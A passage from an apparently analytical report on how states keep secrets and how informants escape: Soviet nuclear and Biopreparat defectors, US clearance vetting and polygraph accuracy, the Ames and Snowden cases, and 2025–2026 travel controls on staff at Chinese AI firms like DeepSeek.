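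The Soviet authorities still let the Germans write home. American and British intelligence intercepted hundreds of the letters and found that the censors had removed place names but left in the weather. In 1951 British analysts used these weather descriptions to look for a group of radiation biologists under Hans Born. They mapped every part of the Soviet Union that had had the weather the group described on particular days. About a dozen of these maps overlapped only in a stretch of the Urals. Rintelen, a member of the group, had also described his journey there, with a day in a city that had an underground railway, a night in a large town, five hours on another train and two hours on a bus. Only Moscow had an underground, and the analysts found one line in the railway timetables that fitted the journey, which ran to Kyshtym. Born's group was within about 20 miles of Kyshtym, close to the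 reactor that had made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

Soviet managers had limited what the Germans could learn. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* says that guards watched the Germans on and off duty and went with them whenever they left the compound. Parallel groups of Soviet scientists worked on the same problems and saw the Germans' results, but seldom shared their own. The Germans had no part in designing weapons.

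The last precaution was a cooling-off period of harmless work before departure, so that a person's knowledge would be out of date by the time they left. In the autumn of 1952 officials took the German specialists at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, off all classified work. Most went home in 1955. Accounts of the delay range from two years in Bukharin to three in Lowenhaupt, with the CIA's report in between. East German officials also prepared for their arrival. *Report on the Specialists returning from the Soviet Union* (1954), written for the party leader Walter Ulbricht, drew on interviews with 100 of the specialists and examined their politics and their links with the West.

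British and American officers had been preparing too, under a program called Operation Dragon. Hertz and several other group leaders ignored their approaches, but many of their subordinates agreed to talk. Riehl defected when he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize. Despite the cooling-off period, the interviews produced detail that Lowenhaupt found "unbelievable". The specialists described the uranium works at Elektrostal step by step. They also identified the site of a uranium enrichment plant that earlier returnees had known only as "Kefirstadt", after the fermented milk people drank there. The Americans thought the specialists' equations for the enrichment process looked familiar, checked them against Fuchs's wartime papers, and found that the Germans had worked from those papers.

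A few scientists talked much later. Heinz Barwich, a German physicist who had also won a Stalin Prize, had dinner with American nuclear experts in Amsterdam in 1957 but said he had promised the Soviets to keep his knowledge secret. According to *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018), Barwich defected from a conference in Geneva in September 1964, while his wife crossed into West Berlin on forged papers.

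### A tailor, a fur hat and a camera

Aerial photography ended much of the cities' concealment, but pilots had to know where to fly. The U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, took its best pictures in a strip only five miles wide. In July 1957 Lowenhaupt had to choose targets in Siberia, including a suspected atomic site near Tomsk, which the Soviet government had closed to foreigners in 1952. He describes in *Mission to Birch Woods* how little information he had.

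A blacksmith who had left Tomsk reported that people joked about calling the city "Atomsk". Another returnee mentioned a secret enterprise, but his interrogator thought he was mentally ill. A German prisoner of war who had worked as a tailor north of the city was more useful, because he had fitted uniforms for the officers in charge of a nearby construction site. He had seen about 12,000 prisoners go to work there within eight days in 1949, and his supervisor had told him it would be an atomic plant. Finally, a CIA officer obtained a fur hat from a former resident of Tomsk, and laboratory tests found traces of slightly enriched uranium on the outside.

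Lowenhaupt targeted the spot where the tailor had seen the prisoners. On 21 August 1957 a U-2 photographed an installation there covering about 40 square miles, with uranium enrichment buildings, reactors and an unfinished plant for separating plutonium. He could not tell from the pictures when each part had started work. In 1958 a defector who had spent seven months on the site as a soldier in a construction brigade supplied many of the dates.

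None of these informants had held a senior post, and the tailor had never worked inside the plant. The Soviet government designed its rules to keep Soviet prisoners from talking, but it eventually sent foreign prisoners home.

According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence first detected Arzamas-16 by intercepting communications, and a U-2 photographed it on 5 February 1960. The CIA's *SAM Activity Near Sarova, USSR* (1961) identifies four anti-aircraft missile sites around the city from satellite photographs. Even erasing places from public records could attract attention. By 1952 Western analysts had noticed that every administrative centre in one area near Krasnoyarsk had vanished from the official Soviet listing. The area contained another closed city.

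By 1965 the Americans had found every Soviet centre that made plutonium or enriched uranium, along with the main warhead plants. They could estimate how much electricity the enrichment plants used. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes one clue, a picture in a Soviet magazine of the control room of the Urals power grid.

Activity inside the buildings was harder to see. Soviet engineers had begun to replace their old enrichment process, gaseous diffusion, with centrifuges, which use far less power. They opened a pilot plant in 1957 and finished a full industrial plant at Novouralsk by 1964. That year American intelligence judged that significant enrichment by centrifuge was unlikely.

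The Germans had worked on centrifuges at Sukhumi, and they said so when they came home. But they had left secret work in 1952, before Soviet engineers put the machines into production. As late as 1967, Lowenhaupt wrote that none of the Sukhumi centrifuge work had gone into practical use. The cooling-off period did not stop the Germans from disclosing what they knew, but it kept them from learning about later developments, and their honest evidence probably helped to mislead the people who relied on it. When Gernot Zippe, an Austrian from the group, patented a centrifuge in the West, Soviet officials who regarded the design as theirs decided not to object, because a complaint would have revealed that they were using it. A Soviet designer later said that the secret had lasted for more than 30 years.

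### Biopreparat's civilian cover

Biological weapons left fewer large traces. They are germs or toxins spread to cause disease, and the laboratories and fermenting tanks that produce them can also be used for medicine. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans their development and production but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union was one of the states that kept the treaty's official text.

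At about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government was building a research organisation called Biopreparat. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) places the start in the mid-1970s. Officials presented Biopreparat as a civilian effort to modernise Soviet biology, which had fallen behind, and some of its institutes did legitimate work, but the military funded the organisation.

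Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director in 1988, said it had about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, 1999). Christopher Davis, who worked for British defence intelligence, put the number of establishments at some 50 in an interview for American television (Frontline, *Dr. Christopher Davis*). They included factories that made equipment for the others, so the program did not need outside suppliers. According to Alibek's *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998), Biopreparat had more than half the staff of the whole Soviet program, which would put the total below about 64,000. The remaining staff worked for the defence ministry.

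Most of these people knew fewer secrets than the size of the workforce suggests. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* mentions several thousand scientists and technicians who worked on the weapons themselves. A machinist in an equipment factory could believe the cover story, and perhaps a biologist studying how a harmless microbe survived drying could too. Davis suspected that some of the staff he met did not know the treaty existed.

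As in other secret Soviet institutes, security departments that answered to the KGB handled clearances and classified papers. Davis noticed guns on the wall of the guardroom at a supposedly civilian institute. But several important institutes stood in or near large cities, including Leningrad and Moscow, so fences mattered less than at Arzamas-16. Control over foreign travel kept scientists there from safely reaching a foreign government.

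### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, in Leningrad. When he joined, he had an unlimited budget to buy Western equipment and hire good staff, but by the mid-1980s the purpose of the work troubled him. He later told the British that he couldn't sleep. *Vladimir Pasechnik*, an encyclopedia biography, says that he began planning to defect in 1988 but had never had permission to go abroad.

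He got it in 1989 for a business trip to France, and used the trip to contact the British. By late October he was in Britain. A 2013 University of Maryland presentation on the program's history describes him as its first major defector.

Western intelligence had already suspected a secret program since an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and Davis says he and his colleagues firmly believed there was one by the mid to late 1980s. Academics had been sceptical of such claims, and the analysts lacked detail about the weapons. Davis was defending his own profession's record, so he may overstate how firm the earlier belief was. Obituaries of Pasechnik emphasize the surprise more. The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) says he showed the West the program's colossal scale for the first time.

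Davis was most alarmed by Pasechnik's description of the program as strategic, meant to strike the population of an enemy country. Analysts had argued over whether any Soviet germ weapons would be for the battlefield. Pasechnik said plague and smallpox were among the program's main agents. Scientists were trying to make plague resistant to antibiotics, and Pasechnik's own team had worked on spraying germs from low-flying robot aircraft.

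The British shared this with the Americans, and on 14 May 1990 the two ambassadors in Moscow delivered a formal protest. Soviet documents that Hoffman obtained show that the defence minister had already blocked a proposal to tell the West a little more, arguing that openness would contradict years of denials. The documents also show that a senior official sent Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a selective account of the program the day after the protest, and that in August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, worked from talking points that included the line "We have no biological weapons."

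After the two sides agreed on visits, Davis went to four sites in January 1991 with a small British and American team. Their hosts had plenty of warning and had cleaned the laboratories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the light in a steel chamber supposedly did not work. When a colleague handed Davis a pocket torch, a man seized Davis's hand and held it for some minutes. The chamber's inner door was badly dented. Davis thought the dents came from explosions in tests of how to scatter germs, but the hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, questions about smallpox delayed the tour for about an hour while staff made telephone calls.

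The team came away more suspicious than before. An informant had told two governments enough to ask for access and to know what the chambers were for, but he could not make the Soviet government confess. The public learned little of this for some time. The Spectator (January 1993) said the British press had never before printed Pasechnik's name.

Alibek left in 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he says that he resigned after 17 years and fled with his family to the United States, where he gave officials their first comprehensive picture of the program. Alibek had helped to run the whole organisation, whereas Pasechnik had known his own institute best. Saxon (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*, notes that Alibek's account confirmed Pasechnik's. Boris Yeltsin's government also acknowledged in 1992 that the program had existed.

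Agreement between two insiders is strong evidence for what both had seen, but Alibek's later warnings had weaker support. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reports that he became an influential voice in Washington on spending against germ weapons. It also reports his claim that Iraq and North Korea might have obtained smallpox through scientists who emigrated, which he could not have learned from his old job.

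### Why so few came out

The evidence is clearest for exit controls. Pasechnik had wanted to leave for at least a year and defected on the first trip he was allowed. Others also defected from places where the West was within reach. Barwich was in Geneva, and a supply officer whom the CIA called "Icarus", who knew many of the atomic program's managers, had held a post in East Germany before he defected in 1950. Family ties seem to have mattered too, since Barwich coordinated his escape with his wife and Alibek brought his family.

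This pattern is weak evidence because officials chose whom to send abroad, and nobody has published how many they sent. Most presumably came home. If thousands of insiders travelled and only a handful defected, loyalty or fear prevented most defections, whereas if Pasechnik was one of a few dozen travellers, restrictions on leaving the country did.

Emigration after the border opened suggests that exit controls had held back some hundreds of people, only some of whom would have disclosed the program. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports a Pentagon adviser's figure of about 300 former Biopreparat scientists who emigrated. That is about 1 percent of the 32,000 employees Alibek reported, though a larger share of the scientists, so the great majority of employees stayed even when they could leave. Many of those who left were probably looking for work, since the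 institute at Obolensk lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996, and emigrating is a much smaller step than informing on one's government.

Loyalty accounts for part of this. Bukharin writes that genuine patriotism and a sense of purpose reinforced secrecy in the nuclear cities, whose residents had lived through the German invasion and believed that the bomb protected them from another war. How the biologists felt about breaking a treaty is less clear. Davis thought some of the staff he met in 1991 feared that his team's findings might implicate them personally under international law. That fear would have given them a reason other than patriotism to keep quiet.

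Fear was strongest under Stalin, when a mistake could send an engineer to a camp, but it continued after him. In the late 1960s the KGB had about 166,000 informers across Soviet society, nearly three for every officer. Its report for 1967 mentions a technician named Malyshev, from an important nuclear installation, among the citizens it had caught trying to pass secrets to foreigners. He does not appear in Western lists of informants. There may have been others like him, so a count of those who succeeded in passing secrets understates how many were willing.

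Malyshev's case also suggests that Soviet insiders had more trouble reaching a foreign intelligence service than insiders in wartime America did. Fuchs had a courier, and Hall could find a Soviet contact by looking for one in New York. In the Soviet Union, KGB surveillance had left Western services relying largely on diplomats and visitors, whom the KGB could watch closely. Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk were off limits to foreigners, so when residents of the closed cities got day passes in 1957, they could leave but had no foreigners nearby to tell. The first centrifuge plant opened that year, and no resident seems to have told the West about it.

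Cover stories instead reduced the number of people who had a secret to give away. They probably explain more of the silence at Biopreparat than in the nuclear cities, where fences and radiation made the general purpose easy to guess. At Krasnoyarsk-26, an underground plutonium plant, some people were convinced they were at an atomic installation, according to a source whose report Burr published, although commanders had forbidden the guards to speculate about it and reminded them that excessive curiosity was an offence.

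The evidence suggests that ignorance and loyalty kept most people quiet, and that exit controls mattered for the few who knew a great deal and wanted to speak. Those few were the most important to contain, since a single institute director changed the Western view of Biopreparat within months, after analysts with suspicions and satellite pictures had failed for ten years to persuade the sceptics.

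### Four figures for each program

The first row below is the least certain because nobody has published a count of the people who understood either program. The nuclear figure is a guess based on the strict division of knowledge inside the plants. *Nuclear Weapons Databook* gives 11 February 1943 as the start of the Soviet nuclear program, three years before the first closed city.

| Measure | Soviet nuclear program | Biopreparat |
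|---|---|---|
| People with real knowledge | Perhaps a few thousand, among tens of thousands who ran the plants | Perhaps several thousand, among about 32,000 employees |
| Duration in secret | About six and a half years, from February 1943 to Truman's announcement in September 1949; some 30 years for the centrifuge plants | About 15 years before the first major defector, and about 17 before Russia's acknowledgement in 1992 |
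| Known informants | At least three Soviet defectors by 1958: "Icarus"; "Gong", a scientist who had worked on uranium enrichment in Moscow and defected in 1949; and the soldier from Tomsk. Returned Germans and former prisoners would add dozens | At least two: Pasechnik and Alibek |
| First outside knowledge | 1945, from reports that German nuclear scientists were leaving for the Soviet Union | October 1989 from an insider; suspicion of a secret Soviet program from 1979 |

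## The United States clearance system: vetting, polygraphs and travel reporting

The Soviet Union kept people who knew its secrets behind a closed border. Americans with security clearances keep their passports, can resign at any time and may find it easy to reach a journalist. The United States government relies instead on choosing these people carefully and checking on them for as long as they have access to secrets. They can still be prosecuted for disclosing those secrets after they leave the job.

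About four million people hold clearances. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy, published its last complete count in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible to see classified information, and 2,949,756 of them had access to it. The others held posts that might require access at short notice.

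Newer figures are less exact. An official quoted in Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025) said that roughly four million clearance holders were in continuous vetting. In September 2026 another official said that 948,000 contractor employees made up about a quarter of everyone enrolled, which implies a total of about 3.8 million (Jamison, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, 2026). But ClearanceJobs' *Clearance reform progress report shows improvement on key metrics, new NBIS timelines* (2024) gives 5.2 million people eligible for access and only 2.4 million who had it.

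Some of the confusion comes from poor records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 28 official headcounts and found 14 inaccurate and 10 incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025).

### The questionnaire and the investigation

An applicant for a security clearance needs a sponsor with classified work to offer, which is why some job advertisements mention clearances. AI companies that take on classified work put some of their staff through the same process.

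The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, which covers about ten years of homes and jobs, along with relatives, foreign friends, trips abroad, debts, arrests and drug use. Lying on it is a crime. Agencies have begun to replace it with a simpler form, but by the end of June 2026 they had collected only a few hundred of the new forms, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform.

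The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations. Its investigators check police, credit and employment records, and for a Top Secret clearance they also interview people who know the applicant. In spring 2026, investigations for the most sensitive class of posts took 82 days on average. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80 percent of workers can start sooner, after a preliminary decision, while the investigation continues. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that DCSA is also testing AI for what an official called "little tiny decisions" that go up to a human.

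An official called an adjudicator then judges the file against 13 guidelines, which ODNI issued in their current form in 2017. Most concern weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could exploit or signs of carelessness, such as heavy debts, close foreign ties, drinking, drug use, crime and earlier mishandling of secrets. The first concerns allegiance to the United States. Adjudicators consider the whole person, so an old, repaid debt may count for little, but they must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. None of the guidelines covers what an applicant would do after discovering that the employer was secretly breaking a treaty.

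A person who loses a clearance can appeal within the government. Courts offer little help, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally leave the decision to the agencies.

### Continuous vetting

For decades the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. DCSA retired these periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Computers now search records of arrests, credit, suspicious bank transactions and foreign travel, and alert a security officer when they find something. Contractors' employees must also update their questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level, Executive Gov reports.

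Most alerts are minor. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter of 2026 and rated 92 percent of them low risk and 2 percent, or more than 10,000, high risk. Across DCSA's caseload, the number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council rated the government's progress on managing risk as "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

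An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and the government knows little about how quickly agencies do. ODNI tells agencies to report how long they take to cut off a person's access after confirming an alert that points to an imminent threat. GAO found this figure missing or incomplete at six of the seven agencies it examined, and DCSA's own computers do not record it. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an inspector general's finding of slow or weak responses at the Department of Homeland Security, although the department denies that the employees went years without proper vetting.

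Agencies may also search public social media posts, which could reveal a person's opinions, but most avoid doing so, partly because they lack the staff, according to ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security clearance reform*.

### Trips, foreign friends and work computers

Cleared staff must also report on themselves. Under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since 2017, they must submit an itinerary before a private trip abroad and wait for approval, although agencies vary in how they apply the rule. They must report close and continuing relationships with foreigners and any contact with a suspected foreign intelligence officer. People with Top Secret clearances must also disclose foreign bank accounts and property. The directive requires all cleared staff to report on colleagues too, for example if they notice a co-worker's unexplained wealth.

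Formally, Americans with clearances need approval to travel abroad, as in the Soviet closed cities, but the penalty for ignoring a refusal is much milder. They can still board the plane, though they may lose their clearance and job, which is a serious threat only to someone who plans to come home. The rule also gives security officers a record of trips to compare with other evidence later.

Monitoring of work computers became much stricter after 2010, when Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programs against insider threats. The programs monitor what people do on the networks and can record their keystrokes and screens. An employee who opens files unrelated to the job may have to explain why.

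Before seeing anything classified, each person signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, which has no end date and still binds them after they retire. It allows them to report wrongdoing through official channels. CIA officers also promise to submit their manuscripts for review before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it contained no classified information.

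### Loyalty boards and Oppenheimer's hearing

Today's guidelines descend from an effort to find Communists in the government. In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal civilian employees. Boards could recommend dismissal if they found reasonable grounds to believe an employee was disloyal, and they could consider "sympathetic association" with any organisation on the attorney general's list. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard to reasonable doubt about an employee's loyalty. The accused often could not learn who had informed on them.

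Secret party members did not admit their membership, so the boards looked for opinions that Communists tended to hold. Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff at the US Employment Service, lost her job on the word of unnamed informants. At her hearing, a board member asked whether she had written to the Red Cross about its segregation of blood by race, and what her position on it was. The Communist Party opposed segregation, but so did many people with no connection to the party. The Supreme Court split evenly on her case in 1951, which left the dismissal in place.

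President Eisenhower replaced Truman's program in April 1953. Under his order, an agency had to find that employing a person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". This changed the test from loyalty to general reliability, so a loyal employee who drank too much could fail it. The order also listed "sexual perversion", and agencies used it to dismiss gay employees, often on the grounds that a foreign intelligence service could blackmail them.

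Oppenheimer lost his clearance under this broader test. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear program, suspended it in December 1953, and a three-member board heard the case the following spring. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program "sufficiently disturbing" to raise a doubt. In 1949 Oppenheimer had advised against a crash program to build the bomb, as had every other member of the scientific committee who was present. The majority said it was not punishing him for his advice, but it objected that he had not supported the program enthusiastically after Truman approved it.

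The commission upheld the result by four votes to one in June 1954, but for different reasons. It cited Oppenheimer's associations and what it called defects of character, including the false story he had told security officers in 1943 about the approach to Berkeley scientists. Lying to an investigator would still count against an applicant today, but the commission already had the story on file when it cleared him in 1947. General Groves, who had cleared him during the war, testified that he would not clear him under the 1954 rules. In 2022 the energy secretary vacated the commission's decision because of flaws in the process.

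Reliability becomes a matter of opinion in cases like these because an agency has to predict whether someone will betray a secret. It relies on traits that it thinks go with betrayal, and disagreement with policy can easily become one of them. Employees cannot be sure what the agency will count against them. Losing a clearance may also end the career of a nuclear weapons designer or a signals analyst, since few employers outside classified work need the same skills.

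A spy can pass a screen for dissent by expressing no unusual views, but an honest objector who argues with superiors attracts attention, as Joseph Rotblat did at Los Alamos. Such screening will therefore tend to silence potential whistleblowers more than recruited spies.

Adjudicators now seldom rely on the allegiance guideline. ClearanceJobs Blog counted only two defence appeals in one year that involved it. In one of them, a contractor who had taken an interest in the QAnon conspiracy theory and a militia movement won his clearance. Political leaders can also have clearances revoked without waiting for an adjudicator. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter during the 2020 election campaign. He accused them of misusing their standing to influence the vote. Such an order affects few people directly,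 but others with clearances can see that they may lose theirs over public statements.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Scher notes that the CIA and NSA require polygraphs for all their personnel. A polygraph records signs such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from changes in these signs whether the person is lying. Screening employees is harder than investigating a particular theft because the questions have to be general. For example, an employee asked whether he has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may worry about a careless remark at dinner.

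The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the scientific evidence, includes an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if one picked a spy and an innocent employee at random, the spy's result would look more deceptive 90 percent of the time. An agency using the test still has to decide how deceptive a result must look to count as a failure.

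| Result | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare innocent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent staff who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Total who fail | 1,606 | 41 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |

The likelihood ratio of a failed test is five at the first threshold, meaning that a spy is five times as likely to fail as an innocent employee (80 percent against 16 percent). Nearly everyone who fails is still innocent, because there are 999 innocent employees for every spy. The second threshold raises the likelihood ratio to about 51 but lets 8 of the 10 spies pass. A pass is then almost no evidence of innocence, since it lowers the chance that a person is a spy only from 0.10 percent to 0.08 percent.

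Real spies are probably rarer than one in a thousand. With only one spy among the 10,000, the first threshold would flag, on average, about 2,000 loyal employees for each spy it caught.

The assumed accuracy is also generous. The National Research Council drew on 57 studies, nearly all of which tested whether someone had committed a particular act, typically a mock crime. About half of the 52 laboratory data sets gave an accuracy index between 0.81 and 0.91, and the council expected polygraphs to be less accurate in real screening. Polygraph examiners replied that people with more to lose show clearer signs of deception, but the council found no compelling theory or evidence for this. It also warned that a spy backed by a foreign intelligence service might learn to beat the test.

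The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research published since 2003 in a 2019 paper and concluded that its quality had hardly improved and that the council's main findings still stood. A more favourable 2011 analysis for the American Polygraph Association put the average accuracy of the techniques it endorsed at about 87 percent, excluding inconclusive results. Even if that figure held for staff screening, most of the people who failed would be innocent, because innocent employees vastly outnumber spies.

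The polygraph may still have some value. The council thought it probably deters some people and leads others to confess, as long as they believe it works. It recommended that agencies treat a failed test as, at most, a reason to investigate further. Scher suggests that a verifier interviewing AI researchers could use the polygraph in the same way. Doctors usually follow a less accurate test with a more accurate one, but investigators have no such second test for spying.

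### Aldrich Ames and Edward Snowden

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with debts from a divorce, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985 and sold information for $50,000. Over the next nine years he received about $2.5 million. He identified nearly all of the CIA's important Soviet sources, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten people he had named. He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991.

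Ames's spending was easier to detect than his lies. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning less than $70,000 a year, and he drove a Jaguar to work. A colleague reported his spending in 1989, but investigators were slow to follow up, partly because Ames said his wife's Colombian family was wealthy. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. Continuous vetting, which checks for suspicious bank transactions, would have had a good chance of flagging him, though an officer would still have had to act on the alert.

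Edward Snowden was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii who came to believe that the agency's surveillance was wrong. Nobody has shown that a foreign service was paying him. He had earlier worked for the CIA, which requires a polygraph, and investigators had renewed his clearance in 2011. The inspector general responsible for that investigation later told Congress there might have been problems with it. A better investigation probably would not have found anything, because Snowden had no suspicious income and did not contact the journalists he later met until late 2012.

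As a systems administrator, Snowden could move large numbers of files without seeming out of place. Officials told Reuters in October 2013 that his site had not yet received the NSA's latest anti-leak software. In May 2013 he told his supervisor that he needed time off for medical treatment, then flew to Hong Kong, where he gave documents to reporters. Their first articles appeared within three weeks. The State Department revoked his passport in June, after he had left the country and spoken publicly.

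A paid spy like Ames has to stay in the job, which gives security officials years to notice him. His payments and his meetings with handlers leave traces. Someone like Snowden only has to avoid notice until he leaves. The prospect of losing his clearance did not deter Snowden because he had already decided to give up his career. The main chance to stop him was while he was copying files.

The second kind of informant is usually more valuable to a verifier. Snowden's information became public, while Ames's went to one government, which used it to kill its own citizens and had no reason to publish it. The US government responded to Snowden's leaks by tightening access. The Project On Government Oversight's *Government security clearances continue to drop, backlogs remain* reports that the number of clearance holders fell by 20 percent between 2013 and 2016, from a peak of 5.1 million, and links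 the decline to Snowden's leaks, a mass shooting by a cleared contractor at the Washington Navy Yard and a series of faulty background checks. The NSA also began to require two people for some tasks that an administrator could previously do alone.

### What anyone has measured

The best evidence is on detection, and it is mostly discouraging. In 1950 the chairman of Truman's Loyalty Review Board told senators that about three million checks had not produced a single case of espionage. A 2017 study for the Defense Department by Katherine Herbig covers 209 Americans whom the government identified as involved in espionage and related offences from 1947 to 2015, about three a year. Nobody can calculate what share of offenders the system catches, because undetected offenders can't be counted and agencies have reasons to keep some successes secret.

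Less is known about selection. In the released copy of ODNI's 2019 report, the government redacted the rates at which intelligence agencies deny and revoke clearances, and even those rates would leave out people who never apply. The Performance Accountability Council says many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting process, but gives no number. If people who distrust secrecy are more likely to give up, the cleared workforce would contain fewer potential whistleblowers. A commonly cited estimate for the loyalty programs from 1947 to 1956 is 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations. Some of those who resigned presumably feared a hearing, but others would have left anyway.

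Deterrence may be the system's largest effect, but nobody has measured it. The National Research Council's view that polygraphs deter some people is based on field reports and indirect evidence. Martin and Mercer say that only limited evidence supports many established personnel security practices. A proper test would need a comparison group of similar people doing similar secret work without the controls, and no agency is likely to run one.

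The change to continuous vetting could have provided a rough substitute, because agencies enrolled their staff at different times. Researchers could have compared how often people disclosed secrets or reported wrongdoing before and after enrolment. But they would have needed reliable records from each agency, and GAO found that 63 percent of the clearance statistics it examined were inaccurate or incomplete.

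## Chinese AI firms: held passports, travel approval and exit bans, 2025 and 2026

Some researchers at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, apparently had to hand over their passports in 2025, which Americans with security clearances don't have to do. In 2026 the Chinese government began to require leading staff at private AI companies to get permission before going abroad. It had for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, but had seldom applied such limits to private firms.

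Most public information about these controls comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, The Information, the Financial Times and Bloomberg. Many other outlets repeated their stories, sometimes with errors, so a dozen articles may rest on the same three sources. The main official document from this period is a set of border rules the government published in July 2026.

### Advice to avoid the United States

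On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. According to a Reuters summary of the story, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials discouraged executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting the United States or its allies unless the trip was essential. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met.

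The authorities advised against these trips but did not ban them outright. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* says that they issued the guidance in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the eastern province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. The Journal gave two examples of its effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February, and the founder of another large AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. The second example is stronger, since Liang may have had other reasons to stay at home.

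The Chinese government's information office did not immediately respond to Reuters. It remained unclear which agency had issued the advice, how many people had received it and what would happen to someone who ignored it.

Being questioned after a trip may matter more to a potential informant than the advice given beforehand. A researcher who met a foreign official in Paris would have to disclose the meeting or lie about it, and a colleague on the same trip might contradict her. Americans with clearances must also report some foreign contacts, but they accepted that duty with the clearance. The Chinese instructions went to people at private companies who may never have agreed to handle state secrets.

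### DeepSeek's passports

DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou whose parent company is the hedge fund High-Flyer. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that attracted worldwide attention because it performed almost as well as the best American models and seemed to have cost much less.

Two months later, The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported that DeepSeek executives had barred some employees who developed AI models from traveling abroad freely. The reporters, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu, cited three people familiar with the company. Two other people told them the Zhejiang government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders.

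High-Flyer enforced the travel limits by holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval, according to NDTV's summary of The Information's story. Firstpost quotes a reporter at The Verge, an American technology site, who wrote that the purpose was to prevent the disclosure of "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". That explanation also came from three unnamed people, probably the same three behind The Information's story, in which case The Verge did not independently confirm it.

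Accounts differ on who gave the order. The Information attributed the travel limits to company executives and only the investor screening to the government. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first says that the Chinese government confiscated the passports, then says that High-Flyer did. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it is unclear whether the company or the authorities imposed the restrictions.

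Nobody reported how many passports High-Flyer held. The Decoder put DeepSeek's staff at about 130 and High-Flyer's at about 200, so the number was probably in the dozens. But DeepSeek was small enough that a few dozen people could include almost everyone who understood how it trained its models.

Some trade press wrongly dates these events to 2026. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, says the controls began at DeepSeek "earlier this year", in March, shortly after R1 came out. They began in March 2025, as Asia Business Daily's article of 22 March 2025 confirms. The mistake makes it look as though DeepSeek's passport rule spread to other companies within two months, when more than a year passed before the next major report.

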